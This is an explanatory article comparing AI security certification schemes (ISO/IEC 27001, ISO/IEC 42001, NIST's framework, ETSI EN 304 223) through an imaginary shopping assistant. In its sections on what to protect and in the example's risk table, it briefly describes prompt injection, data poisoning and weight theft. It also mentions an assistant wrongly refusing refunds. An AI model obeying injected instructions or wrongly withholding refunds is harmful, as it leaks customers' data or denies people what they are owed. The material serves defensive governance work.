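# Certifying AI security: can ISO/IEC 27001-style standards and audits be applied to AI?

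## How ISO/IEC 27001 certification works, and what could be certified in AI

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it can pay an outside firm to audit its compliance and issue a certificate. Customers, who can rarely inspect a supplier's computers themselves, can then consider the certificate when deciding whom to trust with their data. Standards bodies, companies and legislators are now trying to build something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). How well this approach applies to AI depends on what an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers, which is less than the word "certified" suggests.

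The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001. Certification is optional, and ISO notes that some organisations adopt the standard only for the good practice it contains. ISO does not issue certificates or control the firms that do (ISO, 2009). According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), those firms had issued 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, covering 179,877 sites, compared with about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard.

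Under ISO/IEC 27001, information security means preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In ISO's examples, an organisation loses confidentiality when criminals get hold of its customers' login details, integrity when a member of staff accidentally deletes a row in a file, and availability when a database goes offline and there is no sufficient backup. The last two can happen without an attacker.

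### From scope to management review

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, which concerns how an organisation runs one area of its affairs. The management system consists of the policies, roles, risk process, records and reviews that the organisation uses to run that area. A product standard instead fixes the properties of a thing, such as the dimensions of a plug. Quality and environmental management have standards of the same kind as ISO/IEC 27001, with the same clause structure, so a firm can run a single system for several of them.

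The current edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is only 19 pages long. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and apply to organisations of every type and size. An organisation that claims conformity cannot exclude any of them. An imaginary company that sells a customer-service assistant running on its own language model can serve as an example.

The company first decides what its management system will cover and records that scope, as clause 4.3 requires. The scope may be the whole company or only the department that operates the assistant, leaving out the researchers who train the model. ISO (2024), the additional rules for firms that certify to ISO/IEC 27001, defines a management system so that it can cover single functions or sections of an organisation. But the company must also consider its dependencies on anything outside the scope.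 The *Management System Checklist* (2025) from HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation body, turns those rules into questions for certifiers, including whether the client's risk assessment covers shared IT systems, shared databases and outsourced functions. If the assistant runs on the researchers' servers, that dependence belongs in the risk assessment, but the audit can still leave out how the researchers themselves work.

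Top management then has to adopt a security policy, provide the resources and assign responsibilities. Next, the company assesses its risks under clause 6.1.2. It sets criteria for the risk it will accept. It identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, names an owner for each risk, estimates the severity and realistic likelihood of the consequences, and compares the resulting level of risk with its criteria. The method has to give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, but the standard contains no formula or threshold. A company that rates the theft of its model as grave but very unlikely, and accepts the risk for that reason, may well comply with the clause.

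The company chooses a treatment for each risk that it does not accept. It can give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, share the risk with others through contracts or insurance, or knowingly keep the risk. To reduce a risk, it selects controls, which are measures such as access limits, logging or staff training. ISO notes in its definition of the term that controls do not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

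Annex A of the standard is a reference list of controls. Of these, 37 are organisational, such as an inventory of information assets, threat intelligence and rules for suppliers, and 8 concern people, such as background checks and confidentiality agreements. The rest are physical or technological. The controls are worded generally. Control 5.15, on access to information, calls for rules "based on business and information security requirements", and the company has to work out what those requirements are. The company first determines which controls it needs, drawing on any source it likes, and then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has not missed any.

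The company records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it needs them and whether it has put them in place, and gives reasons for leaving out any Annex A control. Risk owners approve a treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. HKAS confirms that a company could obtain a certificate without using any Annex A controls, because it may design its own. The certificate must cite the version of the Statement, so customers can ask the company for that document to find out which controls the certificate is based on.

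The remaining clauses require the company to maintain the system. The company repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes come up. It conducts internal audits to check whether the system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether it works in practice. It must choose auditors so that the audit process is objective and impartial. Top management reviews the audit results together with feedback, measurements and the state of the risk treatment plan, and decides what to improve. When something goes wrong, the company must correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

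The organisation makes two of the choices in this sequence itself, the scope and the level of acceptable risk, and much of the argument about AI goes back to them. In the introduction, ISO presents the standard as a means to assess "the organization's ability to meet the organization's own information security requirements". This allows a dental practice and a bank to use the same 19-page standard, but it also means that two companies with the same certificate may protect similar data to very different degrees.

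This freedom has limits. A company must identify the laws and contracts that bind it, and auditors must make it demonstrate that its risk assessment is relevant and adequate for the scope. A company that simply declared every risk acceptable would therefore struggle to pass the audit. But an auditor who finds the company's reasoning sound has no external minimum to check it against.

### A certification step by step

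A firm called a certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. It mainly follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifying management systems of every kind, which the US accreditation body IAS summarises in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021). The organisation states in its application the scope it wants, its sites, the processes it has outsourced and any consultants who helped to build the management system. The certification body then works out how much audit time the organisation's size, complexity and risks require, and puts together a team.

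In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents. They find out how well the company understands the requirements, check that it is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, the main audit. ISOQAR, a certification body, usually holds stage 2 six to eight weeks later and normally wants the management system to have been running for at least three months (*The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*).

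In stage 2, which normally takes place on site, the auditors check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures, and whether the controls it has declared are in place and effective as a whole. They interview staff, watch processes and inspect records. They may use other methods too, but they are not required to attack the company's systems to test the defences. Stage 1 takes one to two days and stage 2 roughly one to three weeks, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an auditor's account of certifying companies by the same procedure to the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001.

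Auditors cannot check everything in that time, so they look at a sample of the evidence and, where a company runs many sites under one central system, often at a sample of the sites. HKAS expects certifiers to choose the sites partly at random and partly by judgement, considering size, past incidents and sensitive data. They must visit every site with significant risks before they certify. The audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the text of ISO/IEC 17021-1, states that an audit is therefore "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements".

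Auditors may never see some of the client's records, because before the audit the client can declare them too sensitive to show. The certification body must then judge whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants suitable access.

When the auditors find that the company does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not, though several minor ones on the same point can add up to a major one. Suppose the company requires a manager to review access to customer records every quarter. One missed review would probably be a minor nonconformity, but two years without any review would be grounds for a major one, because the auditors would have reason to doubt that the company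 controls the process at all.

The auditors may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or how to fix it. The company has to analyse the cause and fix the problem itself. Before granting the certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity and has a plan for each minor one. If it cannot verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. The people who did the audit may not make the final certification decision.

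The certificate normally runs for three years. Auditors return at least once every calendar year for a surveillance audit, the first time within 12 months of the certification decision. In these lighter audits, they test clauses 4 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls, according to Schellman's *Lifecycle of the ISO 27001 Certification Process*. They also follow up earlier nonconformities and look at changes to the controls. In the third year, before the certificate expires, auditors re-examine the effectiveness of the whole system in a recertification audit, and a new cycle begins.

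Between visits, the company must report major changes to the certification body without delay, and auditors can come at short notice after a complaint or a change. If the company stops meeting the requirements or does not allow audits as often as required, the certification body suspends the certificate. According to IAS, a suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company does not solve the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

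The company finally receives a short certificate. HKAS's *Management System Checklist* (2024) lists the certificate's required contents, which include the company's name and sites, the dates, the edition of the standard and the scope. The company may advertise its certificate, but it may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the certifier has approved a product or service. The imaginary company can therefore write on its website that it has a certified management system, but it cannot sell its AI assistant as a "certified assistant".

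### Accreditation, and how a SOC 2 report differs

A certificate does not by itself show that its issuer is competent, so separate organizations, called accreditation bodies, check the certifiers. According to Sigman, an accreditation body's staff watch the certifier conduct an audit and review its methods and its team's competence, and they repeat this every year. HKAS accredits certifiers in Hong Kong, and ANAB does so in the United States.

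Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the national accreditation bodies. It began full operations on 1 January 2026 and brought together two older international organisations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* describes the organisation's task as managing multilateral recognition arrangements, which help a certificate from an accredited firm in one country count in another. The chain therefore runs from the international organisation to the accreditation body, then to the certification body, and finally to the certified company.

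A firm can also issue certificates without accreditation, and a buyer may not notice the difference. Sigman recalls an organisation that announced it was the first to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, before the final draft was out.

Many American software companies offer their customers a SOC 2 report instead of, or alongside, a certificate. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a reporting scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The firm then issues an attestation, which is a signed opinion within a detailed report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six months or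 a year, and lists the tests the accountants ran and where a control failed. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has none of that detail, but it shows a buyer at a glance that an auditor found the requirements met. SOC 2 has no specific requirements for AI governance, as Sigman points out, but a company can include its AI controls in the examination.

### What there is to protect in an AI system

The imaginary company's assistant combines ordinary software, which ISO/IEC 27001 has covered for years, with some parts that behave differently. The central part is the model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer has adjusted step by step until the model performs its task well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training. This is a familiar confidentiality problem. The weights are files, so the company can list them in its asset inventory, restrict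 access to them and log who opens them.

The training data are the texts, images or records from which the model learned. They may contain personal information, so they again need confidentiality. They also need integrity, because someone who tampers with them can change how the model later behaves, an attack called data poisoning. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, so an attacker may not need to break into the developer's systems.

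Prompts are the inputs a model receives during use: the customer's question, the company's standing instructions, and any e-mails or web pages the assistant reads. All of these reach the model as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that the system will read. For example, a customer complaint might contain a line telling the assistant to send someone else's order history. The attack requires no stolen password, and there may be no faulty code to repair.

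The damage depends on which tools the assistant is connected to, such as a customer database, an e-mail account or a payment system. An assistant that can only answer questions may give a wrong or embarrassing answer, but one with access to the e-mail account and the database can leak customer records.

No control in Annex A mentions data poisoning or prompt injection by name, but the list is explicitly open, and a company may add its own controls for them depending on its risk assessment. Whether an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers AI therefore varies from company to company. Two AI companies may both hold one even if only one of them has considered prompt injection in any depth.

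### The organisation, the system or the model

A certificate for AI could cover an organisation, a deployed system or a model alone. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates cover the organisation, or the part of it in scope. A deployed system is the assistant as customers use it, with its instructions, filters and tools.

The first two already have counterparts in standards and law. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares the main instruments by what each governs. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's management system. The European Union's AI Act covers the AI system, according to its intended purpose, and the roles of the companies that supply and use it. The Act's duties apply to placing a system on the market and using it, and Dhiman warns that a voluntary certificate and legal conformity are not interchangeable, even if a table matches their clauses closely. The Act also regulates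 general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems, through obligations in force since 2 August 2025.

The choice of what to certify matters because threats can involve the organisation, the model or both. The organisation that stores the weights is responsible for protecting them against theft, and testing the model's behaviour will not reveal whether an employee can take a copy. For prompt injection, an auditor can confirm that the company has a process for dealing with it, but finding out whether the assistant resists such attacks requires trying them on the assistant. Data poisoning involves both, since the organisation controls how its data is handled and a successful attack affects the model.

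If the model itself were certified, the many companies that build products on the same few models could all rely on one assessment. But the assessment would leave out much of how each product uses the model. The same model may answer questions about opening hours in one product and move money in another, and an assessor who examined it before anyone connected it to a payment system would have learned little about the second product.

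There are four positions on how to proceed. Some people would extend the ISO/IEC 27001 method to AI by certifying how an organisation manages it, and would let each organisation choose controls based on its own risks. Others want common technical security requirements for AI systems, so that suppliers can no longer set their own. A third group focuses on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable current models or ones close to them, and wants auditors to examine these companies with access to non-public information. Sceptics would not rely on AI certificates yet, because they doubt that auditors can currently verify what a buyer or regulator would assume a certificate shows.

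## The case for certifying how an organisation manages AI

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a counterpart to ISO/IEC 27001 for artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for an AI management system, through which an organisation runs its work with AI. Companies that develop, sell or only use AI can all apply for a certificate. Supporters of this approach think the ISO/IEC 27001 method needs only modest additions to work for AI.

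Their most practical argument is that many organisations have already done much of the work. As Dhiman notes, ISO/IEC 42001 shares clauses 4 to 10 with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, so a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has a risk process, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. In *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, Tamura (2025), who works at the certification firm Schellman, advises such companies to reuse all three. Many organisations could do this, since tens of thousands of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates have already been issued.

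A certifier may also accept one set of documents for information security and AI, and audit both in one visit, as long as the AI parts remain identifiable and combining the work does not make the audit worse. This is covered by ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard for firms that certify AI management systems, published in July 2025. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the standard's rules clause by clause in its checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

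An international network of certifiers and accreditation bodies also already exists, whereas a new scheme for AI would have to build its own. The British certifier BSI was the first to obtain accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the UK's accreditation body, and it also has Dutch accreditation. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, a draft Japanese national standard, has the same technical content as ISO/IEC 42006. DIN (2025), the German standards body, has issued ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft in German and English. A Japanese buyer and an Indian supplier can thus refer to the same requirements. The existing auditors know how to audit a management system, though people disagree about whether they know enough about AI.

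Supporters also value ISO/IEC 42001 because it does not depend on any one technology. It prescribes no type of model, test method or pass mark. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) illustrates this with a diagram of AI work whose parts, such as acquisition, configuration management and quality assurance, come from a general systems-engineering standard. A company must assess the risks of whatever AI it runs, so the same requirement covers a chatbot from 2023 and an assistant that now sends e-mails and pays refunds. A detailed list of defences written for the chatbot would be of little use for the assistant.

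A company can change its controls without waiting for a new edition of the standard. When a new kind of attack appears, the company has to reconsider its risks and add controls if necessary, whereas adding the attack to an international standard would probably take years. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also adapt its yearly surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify the programme it chooses.

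Much of the published case comes from organisations that sell certification. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority and a certifier, tells clients that certification brings better risk management, readiness for regulation and a competitive edge. The arguments about shared structure and existing auditors hold regardless of who makes them, because anyone can check them against the standards. But the claim that certification lowers risk needs evidence from certified companies, which marketing material cannot provide.

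### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

A company that knows ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise the sequence of clauses 4 to 10, which cover context and scope, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement.

One early addition is that the company has to work out its role for each AI system. Dhiman lists the possible roles as provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool does not control the same risks as the firm that trained the model behind it, and the standard does not require them to have the same controls.

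The AI risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 resembles its counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001 but defines risk differently. An information security risk is always a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An AI risk is a risk to the objectives of the AI management system, according to *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take*, a guide from the compliance software vendor ISMS.online. The company sets those objectives itself, and they may include fairness, accuracy or human oversight as well as security. This makes the standard flexible, but it also lets the company choose what its risks are measured against, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not.

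For this step, companies can use ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists typical sources of AI risk, such as a model whose performance drifts over time or whose decisions nobody can explain.

The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. The company examines what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society. The results can differ sharply from those of the risk assessment. If an assistant wrongly refuses small refunds, the company may save money, since few customers will complain over ten euros, but it still has to record their loss in the impact assessment. Tamura recommends doing the impact assessment first, so that its results feed into the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. ISMS.online allows three to six weeks for the two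 assessments together, because the concepts are new even to experienced security teams.

Annex A then offers 38 controls under nine objectives. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system, from specification, testing and release to monitoring and event logs. Five controls concern data, including its quality and origin. Another five concern resources such as tools, computing power and staff. The remaining groups cover AI policy, internal responsibilities, impact assessment, information for users and other affected people, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers.

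As under ISO/IEC 27001, the company summarises its choices in a Statement of Applicability. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, another vendor's guide, warns that auditors read the statement closely and will record a finding if the company excludes a control without a credible reason.

SureCloud also points out that Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, while Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 covers the governance of AI throughout its life cycle. Anyone interested in AI security should therefore be cautious about relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone, because access rights, backups and protection against intruders fall mostly under ISO/IEC 27001. The case for certifying management systems is strongest when a company has both certificates.

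### A customer-service assistant on a bought model

Suppose a firm with 40 employees sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. The assistant answers shoppers' questions, looks up their orders and can approve refunds of up to 50 euros. It runs on a language model that a large developer trained and the firm pays to use. The firm writes the model's standing instructions and connects it to each shop's help pages and order database.

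The firm might define its scope as "the development, operation and support of the customer-service assistant". This scope would exclude the firm's accounting software and the training of the model, which the supplier controls. As under ISO/IEC 27001, the firm's risk assessment must still cover the outside services it depends on. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A scope that covered the firm's help desk but left out the assistant's connection to the order database should fail this check.

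The table shows three of the firm's risks, with matching entries from its Statement of Applicability and the evidence an auditor might choose.

| Risk | Entries in the Statement of Applicability | What the auditor might sample |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper's message contains an instruction that makes the assistant reveal someone else's order (prompt injection) | A.6.2.4, verification and validation: included; the firm tries such messages before each release. The firm's own control: the assistant can open only the orders of the shopper who is logged in | Test results for a few recent releases, follow-up on failed tests, database permissions for two or three shops |
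| The supplier replaces the model, and the assistant starts to approve refunds against the shops' rules | A.10.3, suppliers: included; the contract requires advance notice of model changes. A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring: included; staff check a batch of refunds every week | The contract, one notice of a change and the tests that followed it, weekly checks from different months |
| Shoppers who write in a second language get more wrong answers and lose refunds they are entitled to | A.5.4, impacts on individuals and groups: included; the firm compares error rates by language. A.8.3, external reporting: included; shoppers can report a wrong decision to a person | The impact assessment, the latest comparison, several complaints and the replies to them |

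The firm devised the second control against prompt injection itself, and it probably protects shoppers better than the tests do. If the assistant's login gives access to only one shopper's orders, a successful injection cannot reveal anyone else's. Annex A does not require this design, so a competitor could list the same A.6.2.4 entry, test before each release and still give its assistant access to the whole database. The auditor might question this, because one aim of the audit is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment. The outcome would depend on how seriously the competitor had rated the risk.

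The auditor should also examine the controls that the firm excludes. The firm might exclude A.7.3, which covers acquiring data, saying that it does not train models. If an engineer then mentions in an interview that the team uses old conversations to improve the assistant, that reason no longer holds. The auditor would record a nonconformity, and the firm would have to document where those conversations came from and why it selected them.

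A good auditor would examine related controls together. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team should be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. Here the auditor could pick a complaint from a shopper who lost a refund and ask for the log of the conversation. If the error began the week the supplier changed its model, the auditor would next ask for the supplier's notice, the records of the tests that followed and the weekly refund checks. A missing test would show that the firm does not follow its own procedure, even though the procedure is well written.

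The firm has time to prepare. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note for clients, explains that auditors agree beforehand on the dates and the parts of the business they will visit. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples of information a client may be unable to show. The firm has no access to the supplier's training data, but the certifier will probably decide that it can audit the firm without that data, since the training is outside the scope.

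As in an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, the auditors check whether the firm ran its tests, what the results were and how it responded. They do not need to attack the assistant themselves.

### How many days the auditors get

ISO/IEC 42006 limits how far certifiers can compete by offering shorter audits. A certifier must calculate the audit time using the method in Annex A. It may divide the days among its team members, but it may not reduce the total. It must also add time to evaluate corrective actions when nonconformities make this necessary.

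The calculation starts with the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in the AI life cycle, as defined in ISO's final draft of the standard. Sensiba, a firm that performs these audits, explains how to count them in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. Contractors count as well as employees, and part-time work on AI is converted into full-time equivalents. Sensiba also gives base figures, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006.

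| People in AI roles | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Of the 40 people at the imaginary firm, 14 work on the assistant full time. Six others, in security, legal affairs and customer support, spend half their time on it, which adds three full-time equivalents, and contractors add one more. The total of 18 puts the firm in the band from 16 to 25. The firm has several roles because it buys a model and builds a product on it, so its base figure is 9.5 auditor days. If the certifier treated it only as a provider, the figure would be 4.5. The firm's classification therefore changes the audit time more than hiring another 20 people would.

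The certifier then adjusts the base. NSAI raises or lowers it by percentages for factors such as regulated sectors, the complexity of the AI systems, sensitive uses and third-party arrangements. Suppose the bought model and the power to pay refunds add 20 per cent. The initial audit then takes 9.5 × 1.2 = 11.4 auditor days, so two auditors would need just under six working days. According to Tamura, each surveillance audit takes a third of the initial time, or 3.8 auditor days here. The initial audit and two surveillance audits come to 19 auditor days over the certificate's three-year life.

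These audit days have to cover all of clauses 4 to 10, the controls the firm has included, and writing the report. According to Tamura, auditors go through every included Annex A control in the initial audit, but often only a sample in surveillance audits. An auditor may have an hour or two to review the firm's prompt injection tests, which is enough time to check whether the records exist and whether the firm acted on failures, but not to repeat the tests.

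Headcount is a reasonable measure of how much organisation there is to audit, but a poor measure of how much harm an AI system could do, because 18 people can run an assistant that serves millions of shoppers. The percentage adjustments only partly correct for this. Audit time also grows much more slowly than the workforce. An organisation with several roles gets 6.5 auditor days if it has ten people and 17.5 if it has 175.

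### The NIST framework, which offers no certificate

The best-known alternative is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. It has four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk. Map involves establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure involves testing and tracking those risks, and Manage involves deciding which to deal with first and acting on them. The framework also lists "secure and resilient" among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

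The firm with the shopping assistant could easily use it to map the connection to the order database, measure how often hostile messages succeed, and manage the risk by restricting the assistant's access. In July 2024, NIST added a companion document for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to Dhiman, the document covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions, so it gives an engineer considerably more guidance than the 38 general controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

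However, nobody can obtain a certificate against the framework. It describes desirable outcomes, and each organisation decides which to pursue and how far. It has no mandatory clauses for an auditor to check, so there are no nonconformities that a company must correct. A supplier can say it follows the framework however little work it has done, and a buyer who wants to know how much must investigate. Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 say its main advantage is that a buyer knows someone outside the supplier has looked, and that the supplier had to fix any major faults before it received the certificate.

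A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework together, because the standard allows it to take controls from any source. It could list suitable NIST actions in its Statement of Applicability, and the auditor would then check whether it carries them out. Dhiman finds that organisations often keep the two separate. The security team pursues the ISO certificate, the engineers work with NIST's functions, and the company ends up with two conflicting risk registers.

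### Who holds a certificate, and what it leaves open

Some of the largest AI suppliers obtained certificates early. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had an accredited certificate covering four AI services, including Bedrock, through which customers can use models from several developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an accredited certificate in January 2025. Both announcements came before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the first auditors did not yet have its final rules on scope and audit time. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* mentions companies that want certification as a standard way to answer customers' questionnaires about AI risk.

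These customers may think the certificate covers more than it does. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A shop that buys the imaginary assistant therefore learns that the firm has a working system for managing AI risks, but not whether the assistant will resist hostile messages.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure how much confidence a passed audit supports. They broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions and answered them for an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. They judged whether the operator met each requirement and scored how mature its practices were, for example whether staff monitored and improved them. The operator conformed in 89.9 per cent of the audit entries, but only 34.3 per cent of those conforming entries counted as high assurance. That share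 ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent under other definitions of high assurance.

The researchers invented both the company and the scale, so these percentages aren't evidence about real certificate holders. But they do illustrate that an auditor who asks only whether a requirement is met will give the same answer for a practice that barely exists and for one that the company has refined for years.

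Assessing a single system turns up different problems. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue of detailed criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They found they lacked the data to tell whether the original model worked equally well for different demographic groups. Further testing found inconsistent performance, which they then improved. The researchers were assessing their own system, and they covered only reliability and fairness, so the study provides no evidence about security. Still, a management-system auditor could have confirmed that a testing procedure existed without finding these problems.

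Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can accept all of these limits, because they never offered the certificate as a test result. They think a company's habits matter more in the long run than the condition of its product on one day. A test of the shopping assistant applies only to the version tested. Whether anyone tests the next version depends on procedures, responsibilities and budgets, which the auditor examines.

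Real failures give this argument some support. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve and colleagues also apply their method to this case and describe errors in the car's perception and decisions. But investigators found deficiencies in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident too, which no test of the car could have uncovered.

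Defenders can also point out that certification of a management system can form part of a scheme for certifying products, as ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006. The product certifier can then use the existing certificate instead of auditing the same processes again, and concentrate on the product.

That division of labour would be sensible, provided that someone decides what the product has to withstand. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves this to the supplier. The imaginary firm might try 20 well-known hostile messages before each release, pass every time and show the auditor perfect records. A more careful competitor might try 5,000, fail some and have to explain the failures. Both could receive the same certificate. A large customer may know enough to ask for the test results and compare them, but a small online shop probably will not, and small customers most need a certificate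 they can rely on without checking the tests themselves.

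## The case for common technical security requirements for AI systems

Common security requirements would make it easier for a small shop to judge suppliers, because the shop would not have to decide for itself what an AI system must withstand. Many people in cybersecurity want a common minimum for this reason. They regard an AI system as software with some new weaknesses, so they would extend organisations' existing security controls to cover AI and expect the same controls of every supplier.

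Security staff have used inventories, access limits, logs and backups for decades, and the same measures can protect much of an AI system, including a model's weights and an assistant's connection to a database. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) therefore treats AI security as part of cybersecurity in its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI justifies a separate document with a short list of differences from ordinary software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction comes from something the system reads, such as a web page.

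A common standard can also assign security tasks along the supply chain. The firm with the shopping assistant buys its model from a large developer and sells its product to shops, and each of the three can take security measures that the others cannot. If each chooses its own controls, they may all neglect a task such as warning the shops about a known weakness.

Common requirements would also let buyers compare suppliers without having to read each one's Statement of Applicability and work out whether the differences matter. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the institute's standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for the whole AI life cycle and everyone in the supply chain. In an ETSI press release, Scott Cadzow, who chairs its committee on AI security, called the standard a step towards a "common, rigorous foundation".

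### What ETSI EN 304 223 requires

The standard is 16 pages long and free to download. It divides the life of an AI system into five phases and sets out 13 principles, each with numbered provisions. Counting sub-provisions separately, it has 72 provisions, the same number that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported for the specification that preceded it.

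| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company could therefore ignore 23 of the provisions and still claim to conform.

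Some of those 23 recommendations matter a great deal. Developers must have every system they release security-tested, and the companies that deploy it must test it again beforehand. But the standard only recommends using independent testers with the right technical skills, and only recommends that developers treat a major update like a new model and repeat the security tests. The company running a system must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only a recommendation. Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements, even though that is when a system faces real attackers.

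The standard assigns most of its duties to three roles. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys one in its own infrastructure, maintains it, or does this for others under a contract. A data custodian controls who may use the data and is responsible for its integrity. One company can have several roles. In the example, the company that trained the model is a developer. The firm that built the assistant on that model is also a developer, because it adapted a system, and it is an operator if it runs the assistant for the shops. Each shop is a data custodian for its own orders. The shoppers are end-users, whom the other roles have to inform and protect.

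Because it defines these roles, the ETSI standard can require a developer that finds a security threat it cannot resolve to tell the system operators, who must then tell the end-users. Suppose the model's developer knows that certain hostile messages still get through. A developer that did not disclose this would fail to conform to the ETSI standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, whether the firm hears about it depends largely on the contract it negotiated, and a firm with 40 employees has little power to negotiate with a large developer.

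### Five provisions applied to the shopping assistant

Provision 5.2.1-1 requires all three roles to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these depend on one another. ISO/IEC 27001 also has an inventory control, but a company might list its servers and databases and forget the assistant's standing instructions. Anyone who can edit those instructions can change how the assistant treats refunds, so they should have the same protection as program code. The firm should also list the model's version, its test messages and the connection to each shop's database. An auditor could pick one shop and compare the inventory with what is running.

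Under provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and the company must assess the risk of granting them. The competitor's assistant can open the whole order database, but it answers one shopper at a time, so an auditor can ask why it needs everyone's orders. If the competitor has no good answer, it does not conform to the provision, whatever its risk assessment concluded.

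Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires a developer who hands over model files to others to publish a cryptographic hash for each component, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. The recipient computes the hash again and compares the two. If anyone has altered even a single weight, the strings will differ. This takes little effort, and an auditor can verify it in minutes. However, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer released, so a model poisoned during training will still match. The provision also does little for the firm in the example, which pays to use a model on the supplier's computers and never receives the file.

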